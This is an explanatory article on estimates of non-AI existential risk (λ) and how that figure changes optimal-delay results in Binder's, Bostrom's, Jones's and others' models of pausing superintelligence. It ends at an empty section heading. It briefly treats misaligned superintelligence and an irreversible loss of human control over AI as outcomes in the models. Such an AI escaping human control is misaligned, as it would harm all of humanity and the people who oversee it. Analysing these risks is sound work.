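# Estimates of non-AI existential risk used in analyses of delaying AI

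## What the non-AI hazard is and why analyses of delay need it

The non-AI hazard, written λ (lambda), is the chance, in each year without advanced AI, that humanity loses its long-term future to something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It bears on whether governments and companies should slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

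Supporters of delay usually argue that more time would let researchers make advanced AI safer. But other dangers would remain during those years, and advanced AI might be able to end some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) suggests that an aligned superintelligence, one whose goals match human interests, could help states avoid war and counter new biological weapons. About 170,000 people die every day, and such a system might also cure diseases and reverse ageing. If Bostrom is right, each year without it means more deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Each year also brings a chance that some catastrophe ends humanity's prospects before the system arrives, and λ measures that chance.

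Delay adds to non-AI risk only through the part of λ that superintelligence could remove. A war or asteroid that superintelligence could not stop would threaten the world with or without a delay. By definition, λ also excludes dangers from AI systems already in use, although Bostrom notes that a pause would lengthen the world's exposure to them. The boundary is sometimes unclear. If a terrorist designs a virus with the help of a present-day chatbot, one analyst may count the risk under AI and another under pandemics.

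### Four outcomes, from global catastrophe to extinction

Published risk figures refer to at least four different outcomes, and a figure for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but there is no agreed threshold. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world population. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, meets only the first. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used 10% of the world population dying within five years. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might meet that threshold. One team of climate modellers, cited in the survey,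 estimates that such a war could kill over 2 billion people, about a quarter of everyone alive, although another team expects much less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Even the worse case would fall short of collapse if industry kept running in the rest of the world.

Collapse means the loss of industrial civilisation, whether temporary or permanent. An all-out thermonuclear war could cause it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) expects that survivors would eventually rebuild, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would fail. A collapse followed by recovery after some centuries would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. *Existential catastrophe*, on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify.

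An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by any other permanent loss. The idea goes back to Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, who included outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The shorter definition, in terms of long-term potential, comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and is quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that ruins the environment so thoroughly that people remain foragers forever. Humanity would survive such a disaster but lose nearly all its potential.

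Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, such as when a stable world regime blocks further technological change. A pause on AI that became a permanent ban might therefore count. That risk depends on how governments design the pause, so it needs its own term in a calculation, separate from the background rate.

Extinction, the death of all humans, is the strictest of the four. The usual example is an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck 66 million years ago, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some scholars think pockets of people would survive even that. In the XPT, a fall in world population below 5,000 counted as extinction, so a disaster with 4,000 survivors would qualify even if their descendants later repopulated the planet.

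Permanence is harder to define than a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute needed a measurable definition of "unrecoverable collapse" for a study that asked forecasters about existential catastrophe. Jhrosenberg explained to a reader that a collapse would qualify if, for at least a million years without a break, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. No one will ever check such a forecast, but the definition at least stops one forecaster from using the term for a bad century while another uses it for a permanent collapse.

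The estimates depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) in the XPT gave a 9% chance of global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, with AI among the causes. Using the catastrophe figure in a model of extinction risk would overstate the danger ninefold.

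### The hazard rate and the survival formula

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The condition matters because humanity can suffer a terminal disaster only once.

Let S(t) be the probability that no existential catastrophe has occurred by time t, and suppose that λ stays constant. In any short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the remaining survival probability disappears. The rate of decline is therefore proportional to what is left:

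dS/dt = −λS

Starting from certainty, S(0) = 1, the solution is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year and the wait is 50 years. Then λt = 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, and exp(−0.05) is about 0.951. Humanity has a 95.1% probability of surviving the wait, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens at some time within the period, is 4.9%. Multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years would give 5%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later years even when a catastrophe has already happened. The difference is trivial over a few decades, but over a thousand years multiplication gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%.

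Treating λ as constant simplifies the calculation, but Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear. If the hazard changes over time, the sum of each year's hazard replaces λt, and the risk added by a delay depends on when the delay happens as well as how long it lasts.

### State risk and transition risk

The survival formula suits risks that accumulate over time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called these state risks and distinguished them from step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the book with the distinction, while noting some earlier mentions. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. For example, without any means of deflecting asteroids, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving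 from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

In these terms, deploying superintelligence is a transition risk, and λ stands for the state risk of the world before it. In a question to Ord, Fitch said that state risks need to be dealt with as fast as possible, while transition risks need careful management. A delay model weighs the AI transition risk removed by waiting against the downsides of waiting, including continued exposure to the state risk.

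Real dangers do not divide neatly into state risks and step risks. EA Forum associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, since human activity accounts for most of the total. Nuclear arsenals are an exception, because people built them but they pose a risk in every year that they stand ready. New biotechnology is a mixed case, since a dangerous technique may bring a high risk when it first spreads and a lower, lasting risk afterwards. Including that initial risk in a constant λ spreads it over years in which it does not occur.

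According to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom judged the state risk of remaining in the pre-AI world to be low relative to the risk from AI itself, which suggests that waiting adds comparatively little danger. The same instalment includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. Amodei argued that if the hard step lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been. The hard step is then more likely to be a danger that comes before AI, possibly one nobody has thought of.

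The argument yields no number, and it fails if the hard step lies in the past, such as the origin of life. One participant in the discussion concluded that it does, because the known dangers combined do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then never leave the planet. The lack of visible alien civilisations is therefore weak evidence about λ, but it explains why some people estimate λ to be higher than a list of known threats would justify.

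### Whose interests the calculation counts

A delay model needs a standard of value as well as a hazard. The literature uses two standards: a person-affecting one, which judges a decision by how it turns out for people who exist now, and an impersonal one, which counts everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is an early explanation of how the assessment of delay differs between the two.

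From the impersonal standpoint, starting the future slightly later loses little of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of existential risk is as bad, in expectation, as ten million years of delay, a figure Bostrom gives as a minimum. A one-year delay in itself loses a billionth of the future, while a hazard of only one in a million per year loses a thousand times as much in expectation. On this view, nearly all the expected loss from waiting therefore comes from λ, and an error in λ causes an almost proportional error in the estimated loss.

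For people now alive, ordinary death is a much larger risk than non-AI existential catastrophe. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standpoint and observes that most earlier work took the impersonal one. He assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life, which corresponds to a mortality hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Adding a λ of 0.1% raises the total to 2.6%, and adding a λ of one in a hundred thousand makes no visible difference. The paper's basic model derives the hazard before superintelligence from life expectancy alone, with no separate term for existential catastrophe.

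This would change if medicine advanced without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 a year, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. A λ of 0.1% would then exceed the risk from all other causes of death combined, and people who cared only about their own survival would have as much reason to want a good estimate of λ as people concerned with the distant future.

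The standpoint also determines which of the four outcomes belong in the model. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because only the third prevents all later human history. For people alive at the time, the difference between the first and second is far larger. An impersonal model can therefore nearly ignore a war from which civilisation recovers, unless the war makes a later existential catastrophe more likely. A person-affecting model has to include the deaths from such a war. For example, a yearly chance of one in a thousand of a war that killed a quarter of humanity would add 0.025 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of dying, even if the chance of extinction were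 zero.

### The range of published values

Estimates of λ run from roughly one in a thousand a year to far below one in a hundred thousand. Ord's figures are near the upper end. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites his estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics over the coming century, or an average of about 0.03% a year from that cause alone. A calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, also in ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey, is near the lower end. They inferred from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that natural causes carry a yearly extinction risk of less than 1 in 870,000. Using that bound for the whole of λ assumes that weapons and laboratories add no risk. Seth Baum has also objected that the bound neglects the fragility of modern civilisation, which early humans did not depend on.

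A hazard of one in a thousand a year amounts to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe over a ten-year delay. At one in a hundred thousand a year, the chance is 0.01%, and at the Snyder-Beattie bound it is about 0.001%.

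## Where the figure enters a delay model and how much it changes the answer

In the simplest delay model, which Bostrom credits to Damon Binder (2021), λ is the only drawback of waiting. Other models also count ordinary deaths, postponed economic growth or the danger from AI systems already in use, and in some of them λ hardly affects the result. Even in Binder's model, how much λ matters depends on how fast safety research reduces AI risk.

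### Binder's model

Binder assumes that humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it chooses. An aligned system would let humanity reach its full potential, which no later catastrophe could undo, while a misaligned one would cause human extinction. Until someone builds it, the world faces the background hazard λ. The aim is to maximise the probability of the good outcome, so the model treats all good futures as equally good and ignores outcomes worse than extinction.

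Let r(t) be the probability that a system deployed at time t turns out to be misaligned. To succeed, humanity has to survive until t, which has probability exp(−λt), and then deploy an aligned system, which has probability 1 − r(t). The chance of success is therefore

P(t) = (1 − r(t)) · exp(−λt)

and its rate of change is

dP/dt = exp(−λt) · [−r′(t) − λ(1 − r(t))]

Since exp(−λt) is always positive, waiting helps whenever the bracket is positive. The term −r′(t) is the speed at which AI risk falls. The term λ(1 − r(t)) is the rate at which other catastrophes destroy futures that AI would have left intact. The factor 1 − r(t) is there because a nuclear war doesn't change the outcome if AI would have killed everyone anyway.

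To get numbers, Binder supposes that AI risk starts at r0 and falls by a constant proportion k each year, so that r(t) = r0·exp(−kt). The speed of the fall is then k·r. Waiting stops paying when k·r = λ(1 − r), and solving for r gives the acceptable AI risk:

r* = λ / (λ + k)

It is better to wait while AI risk is above the acceptable level, r*, and to deploy once it falls below that. In Binder's example, AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, so r* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Binder chose both inputs for illustration and did not estimate them.

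A single government may face a higher hazard than humanity does, because it can lose a war that the species survives. If a government under nuclear threat put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, the same formula would have it deploy once AI risk fell below 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. Such a government would deploy a system that humanity as a whole should still be making safer. Binder concludes that if a laboratory published a safety technique that cut AI risk from 12% to 5%, the threatened government would have reason to deploy at once. Total risk could then rise if the government would otherwise have waited for others to make the technology much safer.

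The model also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. Deploying now succeeds with probability 1 − r0, while waiting until t succeeds with probability at most exp(−λt), even if the system is perfectly safe by then. Waiting more than −ln(1 − r0)/λ years is therefore never worthwhile. With r0 at 10%, the limit is about 105 years for λ = 0.1% and about 10,500 years for λ = 0.001%. As long as λ stays above some positive minimum, deploying any system with some chance of being aligned becomes the right choice at some point, because the background hazard would otherwise eventually destroy humanity.

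The stopping rule can lead to deployment too early because it compares each moment only with the next. Suppose AI risk stays at 10% for ten years while researchers lay the groundwork, and then drops quickly to 1%. Under the rule, developers would deploy in the first year because the risk isn't falling yet. But at λ = 0.1%, waiting out the decade would add only about one percentage point of non-AI risk and would reduce AI risk by nine.

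### How much λ changes the best delay

The best delay is the time AI risk takes to fall from r0 to r*:

t* = (1/k) · ln(r0/r*)

Suppose that AI risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year. With λ at 0.1%, the acceptable risk is about 1% and the best delay is about 23 years. With λ at 0.001%, the acceptable risk is about 0.01% and the best delay is about 69 years. A hundredfold cut in λ lowers the acceptable risk about a hundredfold but only triples the delay, because each tenfold reduction in AI risk takes about 23 years.

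For shorter pauses, the choice of λ makes even less difference. Deploying now gives a 90% chance of success. A five-year pause lowers AI risk to 6.1%, and the chance of success becomes 93.5% if λ is 0.1% and 93.9% if λ is 0.001%. The pause improves the chance of success in both cases, and would stop doing so only if λ exceeded about 0.86% a year, several times the highest published figures.

A planner who guesses λ wrongly loses less than one might expect. Someone who believes λ is 0.001% and waits 69 years, when the true value is 0.1%, has a 93.3% chance of success, compared with 96.7% for the best possible choice and 90% for immediate deployment. The opposite error lowers the chance of success by less. Waiting only 23 years when λ is really 0.001% gives 99.0% instead of 99.9%.

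The results change if safety progress is slow, with AI risk starting at 5% and falling by only 1% of its current level each year. With λ at 0.1%, the acceptable risk is 9.1%, which is above the initial 5%, so the best choice is to deploy now. With λ at 0.001%, the acceptable risk is 0.1%, and the best delay is about 390 years.

| λ per year | Best delay (r0 = 10%, k = 10%) | Gain from a five-year pause | Best delay (r0 = 5%, k = 1%) | Gain from a five-year pause |
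|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | −0.6 points | none | −4.4 points |
| 0.1% | 23 years | +3.5 points | none | −0.2 points |
| 0.01% | 46 years | +3.9 points | 162 years | +0.2 points |
| 0.001% | 69 years | +3.9 points | 391 years | +0.2 points |

The gains in the table are changes in the probability of success, compared with deploying now. In the slow case, a five-year pause moves that probability by about a fifth of a percentage point in either direction for any λ of 0.1% or less, so a mistake about λ matters little. It would matter much more under a policy lasting centuries. If a society waited 391 years because it believed λ was 0.001%, and λ was really 0.1%, its chance of success would be 68%, compared with 95% if it had deployed at the start.

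The estimate of λ can determine whether any delay is worthwhile. Setting the bracket to zero at t = 0 shows that starting to wait is worthwhile when λ is below k·r0/(1 − r0). With both r0 and k at 10%, this threshold is 1.1% a year, and every estimate in the published range falls below it. With r0 at 5% and k at 1%, the threshold is 0.05% a year, and published estimates fall on both sides of it. In that case, two people who agree about AI could disagree about a delay solely because they trust different sources on nuclear war and pandemics.

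Most of the argument about pauses concerns k, on which people differ even more widely. In one online debate, a participant thought that a well-timed five-year slowdown would cut existential risk from AI roughly in half. Elsewhere, a sceptic considered a case in which five years of delay removed only 0.001 percentage points. If the initial AI risk is 10% and five years halve it, the pause lowers total existential risk as long as λ is below about 1.1% a year. If five years remove only 0.001 points, λ would have to be below about 1 in 450,000 a year. The first participant therefore hardly needs an estimate of λ, but in the sceptic's case even a very low estimate would rule out the pause.

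### The values that authors plug in

The figure of 0.1% a year is common in informal discussion. One forum commenter assumed it for non-AI existential risk, assumed a 10% risk from AI developed immediately, and reasoned that a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it brought AI risk below 9%. This is a simplified version of Binder's calculation, in which ten years at 0.1% adds one percentage point of risk. Like Binder, the commenter did not explain how the 0.1% was derived.

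*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) instead takes its non-AI risk figures from Ord's *The Precipice*. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by one percentage point. That yearly reduction is about 300 times larger than the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics, which Ord's figures put at only about 0.003% a year. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk. A thousand years at 0.003% a year would add about 3%, far less than the 50% risk from AI that the wait would remove.

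The comparison changes when it includes future technologies. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other human-made dangers, foreseen and unforeseen, combine to about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09% a year, which gives some support to the conventional 0.1%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the categories with the least evidence. A fall in AI risk of one percentage point a year would still be about eleven times as large as the 0.09%.

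McAleese, however, treats these dangers as step risks that arrive with particular inventions, rather than spreading the 8% evenly over time. A delay then adds little risk if no such invention appears during it, and a great deal if one does. This supports an argument for building superintelligence early, so that an aligned system is available to help with synthetic biology or nanotechnology when they mature. But McAleese points out that building AI sooner also leaves less time to make it safe. Governments could avoid this problem by slowing the other technologies as well, if they could coordinate well enough.

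A reviewer doubted the assumption that AI risk falls by a steady one point a year, because getting from 50% to 49% should be much easier than getting from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that a growing number of researchers and the increasing relevance of their work might offset diminishing returns. The shape of the decline considerably affects how much λ matters. If AI risk falls by one point a year, the best delay is 50 years whether λ is 0.1% or 0.001%, because waiting lowers total risk until AI risk reaches zero. If AI risk instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, the yearly drop also starts at one point but shrinks to a tenth of a point by the time AI risk is down to 5%. That is about the same size as a λ of 0.1%, so the best length of delay depends on λ.

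The reviewer also questioned whether an aligned superintelligence would reduce every other risk to zero. If it removed only half of λ, only that half would count against delay in the model, and the acceptable AI risk would fall by nearly half.

*Differential technological development* describes an earlier, simple model that takes its figures from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. With those figures, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme risks. Beckstead (2015), in *Simple DTD model*, sets out a comparison of this kind between the extinction risk from advanced AI and the risk from everything else. The case for speeding up AI depends on how the respondents rated those other risks and on how much less safe AI becomes when it arrives sooner.

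Another forum commenter also arrived at about 0.1% a year, but as the additional existential risk they would accept to avoid one year of delay. This figure took everything into account, including possible wars and pandemics. It dropped to 0.002% when the commenter excluded such outside shocks and counted human deaths as the only harm from waiting.

Outside shocks therefore account for nearly all of the 0.1%, but most of them would not themselves be existential catastrophes. The commenter assumed that the United States was already taking strong action on AI safety, and put the chance of a shock that disrupted this at around 1% a year. After such a shock, someone might build powerful AI under worse governance. If one shock in a hundred years raised the eventual AI risk by ten percentage points, the expected increase in risk would be 0.1 points a year, even if no shock killed more than a small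 part of humanity. It would be a mistake to use this 0.1% as an estimate of λ, and adding it to a separate estimate of λ would count some of the same wars and pandemics twice. Another participant in the discussion thought that governments would accept far less, closer to 0.01% for each year gained.

Binder's model has a single deployment, which makes it easy to compare AI risk with λ. With several deployments, their total risk has to be compared with the hazard the models would remove. In *What is the risk level below which you’d be OK with unpausing*, a discussion of when to lift a pause, one commenter would accept somewhat more AI risk because AI might help with climate change and nuclear war, but noted that solving those problems might require several more generations of models, each with its own risk of perhaps 1 in 10,000. Ten such generations would carry a total risk of about 0.1%.

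### Reading a discount rate as extinction risk

Economic models of AI risk often have no separate term for λ, but they do have a discount rate, ρ, the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future welfare. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the main illustration, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer. The society should stop running the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction rate, which here is ten.

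How long the society runs the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which it loses value slowly, the society runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more risk-averse assumption, it stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. The discount rate, ρ, affects neither result. Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive immediately, so total welfare is a constant yearly flow divided by ρ, and changing ρ scales the gains and losses equally.

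Houlden's 2024 commentary on the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, notes that one could also interpret ρ as the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI. If there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive next year, a unit of welfare next year is worth 0.99 units today, as if the planner discounted at 1%. Economists have used both individual mortality and human extinction to justify discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds a risk of human extinction to a model by Blanchard in which individual mortality alone produces a constant discount rate.

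The equivalence is sound, but typical discount rates are far too high to serve as estimates of λ. Houlden cites official rates of 2% in the United States and 3.5% in Britain, and suggests that people focused on the long-term future would choose less than 1%. A constant extinction hazard of 1% a year would give a 63% chance of extinction within a century, while 2% would give 86% and 5% more than 99%. Even by Ord's estimates, the risk from everything except AI is only around 9%. Discount rates are higher because they also cover impatience, people's own mortality and the expectation that later generations will be richer.

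Another difference matters more for delay. In Binder's model, λ disappears once an aligned superintelligence exists, and the only benefit of deploying sooner is that λ ends sooner. A discount rate ρ continues to apply afterwards, so if it is interpreted as a hazard, it represents dangers that AI does not remove. It can still make a planner impatient, since people might die before they enjoy the benefits of AI, but it leaves out the benefit of AI preventing a war or a pandemic.

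Houlden extends the model to include pauses. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from the AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows at 2% a year during the pause. The pause reduces welfare in most of the cases considered. It helps only when extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In another version, the planner chooses the length of the pause, and a lower discount rate lengthens it. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code had found local optima instead of the best overall solutions, so the exact lengths are unreliable.

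Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, explicitly includes the competing risks of nuclear war and asteroid impacts in the discount factor, which is set at 0.99 a year. Jones is estimating how much to spend on safety, and λ has little effect on the answer. Over the ten years that Jones allows before the AI risk arrives, a λ of 0.1% lowers the value of surviving it by about 1%, and a λ of 0.001% lowers it by about 0.01%. By comparison, Jones lets the unmitigated AI risk range from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove range from none to all.

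### Recent models in which the danger of waiting comes from AI

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) replaces λ with the hazard from AI systems that are already running. Like Binder, it compares the safety gained by waiting with the exposure during the wait. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Models in use create a state risk, and each advance to a stronger model adds a step risk. A pause prevents new step risks, but the state risk from existing models continues.

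In Gan's scenario, a laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A policy that puts much more computing power into safety research reduces this to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the policy's promises to be met. The policy may delay each milestone by at most 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Over those 12 months, a non-AI hazard of 0.1% a year would add 0.1 percentage points of risk, while the policy would reduce AI risk by 67 points. Gan also examines a proposal to limit the risk a company may run to about 1% a month. Converted to a monthly rate, the same non-AI hazard is less than a hundredth of that limit.

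The gap is about as wide in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development and how to verify them. The probability of catastrophe is 80% if the competitors race and 6.7% if they both keep to a 24-month pause. With a slower transition to advanced AI, the figures are 87% and 26.1%. Two years at a λ of 0.1% would add less than 0.2 percentage points to any of these. If the models are roughly right about AI, uncertainty about other existential risks is too small to affect a decision about a one- or two-year pause. λ matters more to a reader who puts AI risk at 1% or 2% and doubts that a pause would lower it much.

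### Why λ hardly matters in Bostrom's paper

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, λ changes the answer very little once ordinary deaths count against waiting. The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it works. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when (1 − x)·1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Adding a λ of 0.1% a year reduces the 40 years to about 38.5 and raises the threshold by about 0.1 percentage points.

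The timing model lets AI risk fall while people wait. Call the yearly death rate before superintelligence m0, which is 1/40, and the rate after a successful launch m1, which is 1/1,400. Expected remaining life is then the sum of the years lived before the launch and, for those who survive both the wait and the launch, the 1,400 years after it. With k again as the rate at which AI risk falls, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches

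(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

This is nearly Binder's formula with mortality in place of λ. The term m1 appears because people still die occasionally after a successful launch.

With k at 10%, the acceptable AI risk is 19.4%, about twenty times as high as in Binder's example. Adding a λ of 0.1% to m0 raises the acceptable risk to 20.1%, while adding a λ of 0.001% leaves it at 19.4%. If AI risk starts at 50%, the best delay is about 9.1 years with the higher λ and 9.5 years with the lower one, a difference of roughly four months. In Binder's model, with the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best delay is 39 years with the higher λ and 85 years with the lower one.

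The 2.5% mortality rate is debatable. It assumes a constant death rate, but most people are younger than the age at which death becomes common, and only about 0.7% of the world population dies each year. The actual death rate is arguably the better input for a pause of a few years. The acceptable AI risk would then be about 5.9%, and a λ of 0.1% would raise it to about 6.7%. Mortality would still be the larger input, at seven times λ instead of twenty-five times.

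If medicine advanced far enough without superintelligence, m0 and m1 would cancel. With λ at 0.1% and k at 10%, the acceptable AI risk would drop to just under 1%, almost exactly Binder's result. Bostrom's calculations for that case show only moderately longer pauses, mainly because he also discounts the future at 3% a year and assumes most safety progress comes soon after the technology is ready.

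In the basic version of this model, where the benefit of superintelligence is a longer life, a higher discount rate ρ leads to a later launch, because the extra centuries count for less while the risk of dying at the launch counts almost in full. One would expect the opposite if ρ acted like a hazard, since a higher λ always leads to an earlier launch. If life after superintelligence is also much better than life before it, a higher discount rate leads to an earlier launch, because delay postpones the improvement as well.

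Bostrom also considers safety progress that varies over time. It might be very rapid in the first weeks or months after a deployable system exists, because researchers can study the real system, and then slower for years. In Binder's formula, if k is 100% a year and λ is 0.1%, the acceptable AI risk is only 0.1%, so waiting is nearly always right. Once k falls to 1%, the acceptable risk is 9.1%. An estimate of λ therefore helps little in deciding whether to pause at the start of such a period, but it could help in deciding when to end the pause.

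In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today and leaving the impersonal analysis for later, although much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised future generations. Many living people also care about those generations, and Bostrom's calculation omits this preference. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

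Bostrom has defended the person-affecting calculation as one part of a more plausible overall view, and says it is worth studying separately because ethics is complicated. According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally.

The point about future generations affects how much the estimate of λ matters, while Häggström's demand for consent does not. A person who wants humanity to continue after their own death has a reason to fear extinction that does not apply to ordinary mortality. The more weight they give this reason, the closer their calculation comes to Binder's, and the more they need a good estimate of λ.

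### How low λ can go before it stops mattering

On the impersonal standard, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* treats a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk as worth a delay of at least 10 million years. A year of delay is therefore, in itself, no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance of existential catastrophe. If λ is the annual non-AI existential risk, the total harm from waiting a year is equivalent to a risk of about λ + 10⁻⁹. Most of that total comes from λ unless λ is around one in a billion or lower.

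Published estimates are far above this floor. The Snyder-Beattie bound on natural extinction risk, for example, is more than a thousand times higher. Even if the true natural risk were a hundredth of that bound and people posed no danger, λ would still outweigh the lost time by a factor of about eleven.

Even without any non-AI hazard, the impersonal calculation would justify delays of millions of years, the scale discussed in *Astronomical Waste*, only if safety progress were extraordinarily slow. If 10⁻⁹ replaces λ in Binder's formula, and AI risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 160 years. After that, another year of research lowers AI risk by less than 10⁻⁹.

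For people with mixed values, the minimum harm from waiting is higher. The commenter quoted earlier equated a year of ordinary deaths with 0.002% of existential risk. If λ is 0.1%, it is fifty times as large as that figure. If λ is 0.001%, it makes up only a third of the total harm from waiting, and a more precise estimate would change little.

Discounting also raises the floor. In one forum debate about pausing AI, a participant argued that even people concerned with the distant future should discount it slightly, because forecasts become less reliable over longer periods. When nearly all the value lies after superintelligence arrives, the discount rate adds to λ in the loss from waiting. A discount rate of 0.1% a year would equal the conventional value of λ, and a rate of 1% a year would exceed every estimate in the published range.

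## Estimates by individual scholars

Most of the quoted figures for the chance of humanity's destruction go back to four scholars: the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees, Bostrom and Ord. None of them was estimating λ. Only Ord gave a number for each cause. Leslie, Rees and Bostrom each gave a single total without a separate share for AI, and their totals covered different outcomes and periods.

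### Leslie and the Doomsday argument

In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie put the probability of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a 30% chance of extinction. In *The end is nigh*, an article from the same year, he described the reasoning behind a slightly higher figure of 40%. He began with a "guesstimate" of 5%, after considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and more exotic dangers such as accidents in particle physics. He also considered AI, and worried about the computers that control nuclear weapons and about AI researchers who thought it might be good if machines replaced everyone.

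He then raised the 5% to 40% because of the Doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised. About one in ten of all humans born so far are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now have an ordinary place in the sequence of human births. If it survives for many more centuries, they are among the earliest, perhaps one in 10,000 of all people who will ever live. The argument treats our place in the sequence as evidence of early extinction because we would be more likely to have that place if humanity died out soon.

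By Bayes' rule, the new odds of early extinction are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of those two fractions. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The ratio is 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000, so the new odds are 1,000 to 19, a probability of 98%. Leslie raised his estimate only to 40%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 13, and the 30% in the book corresponds to about 8. He evidently gave the argument limited weight, but the article contains no calculation.

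Critics attacked both parts of Leslie's estimate. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review in the London Review of Books, called the Doomsday argument a case study in "probabilistic illusion". In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell complained that Leslie assessed risks one by one but declined to combine them, although actuaries have standard methods for doing so.

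The Doomsday argument raises Leslie's estimate of the chance that humanity ends within five centuries from 5% to 30%, with AI included in both figures. For a delay model, this raises the average annual risk roughly sevenfold, from about 0.01% to about 0.07%. The argument concerns when humanity ends, not how, so it can't be used to divide the increase between AI and other causes.

### Rees's even odds and Bostrom's lower bound

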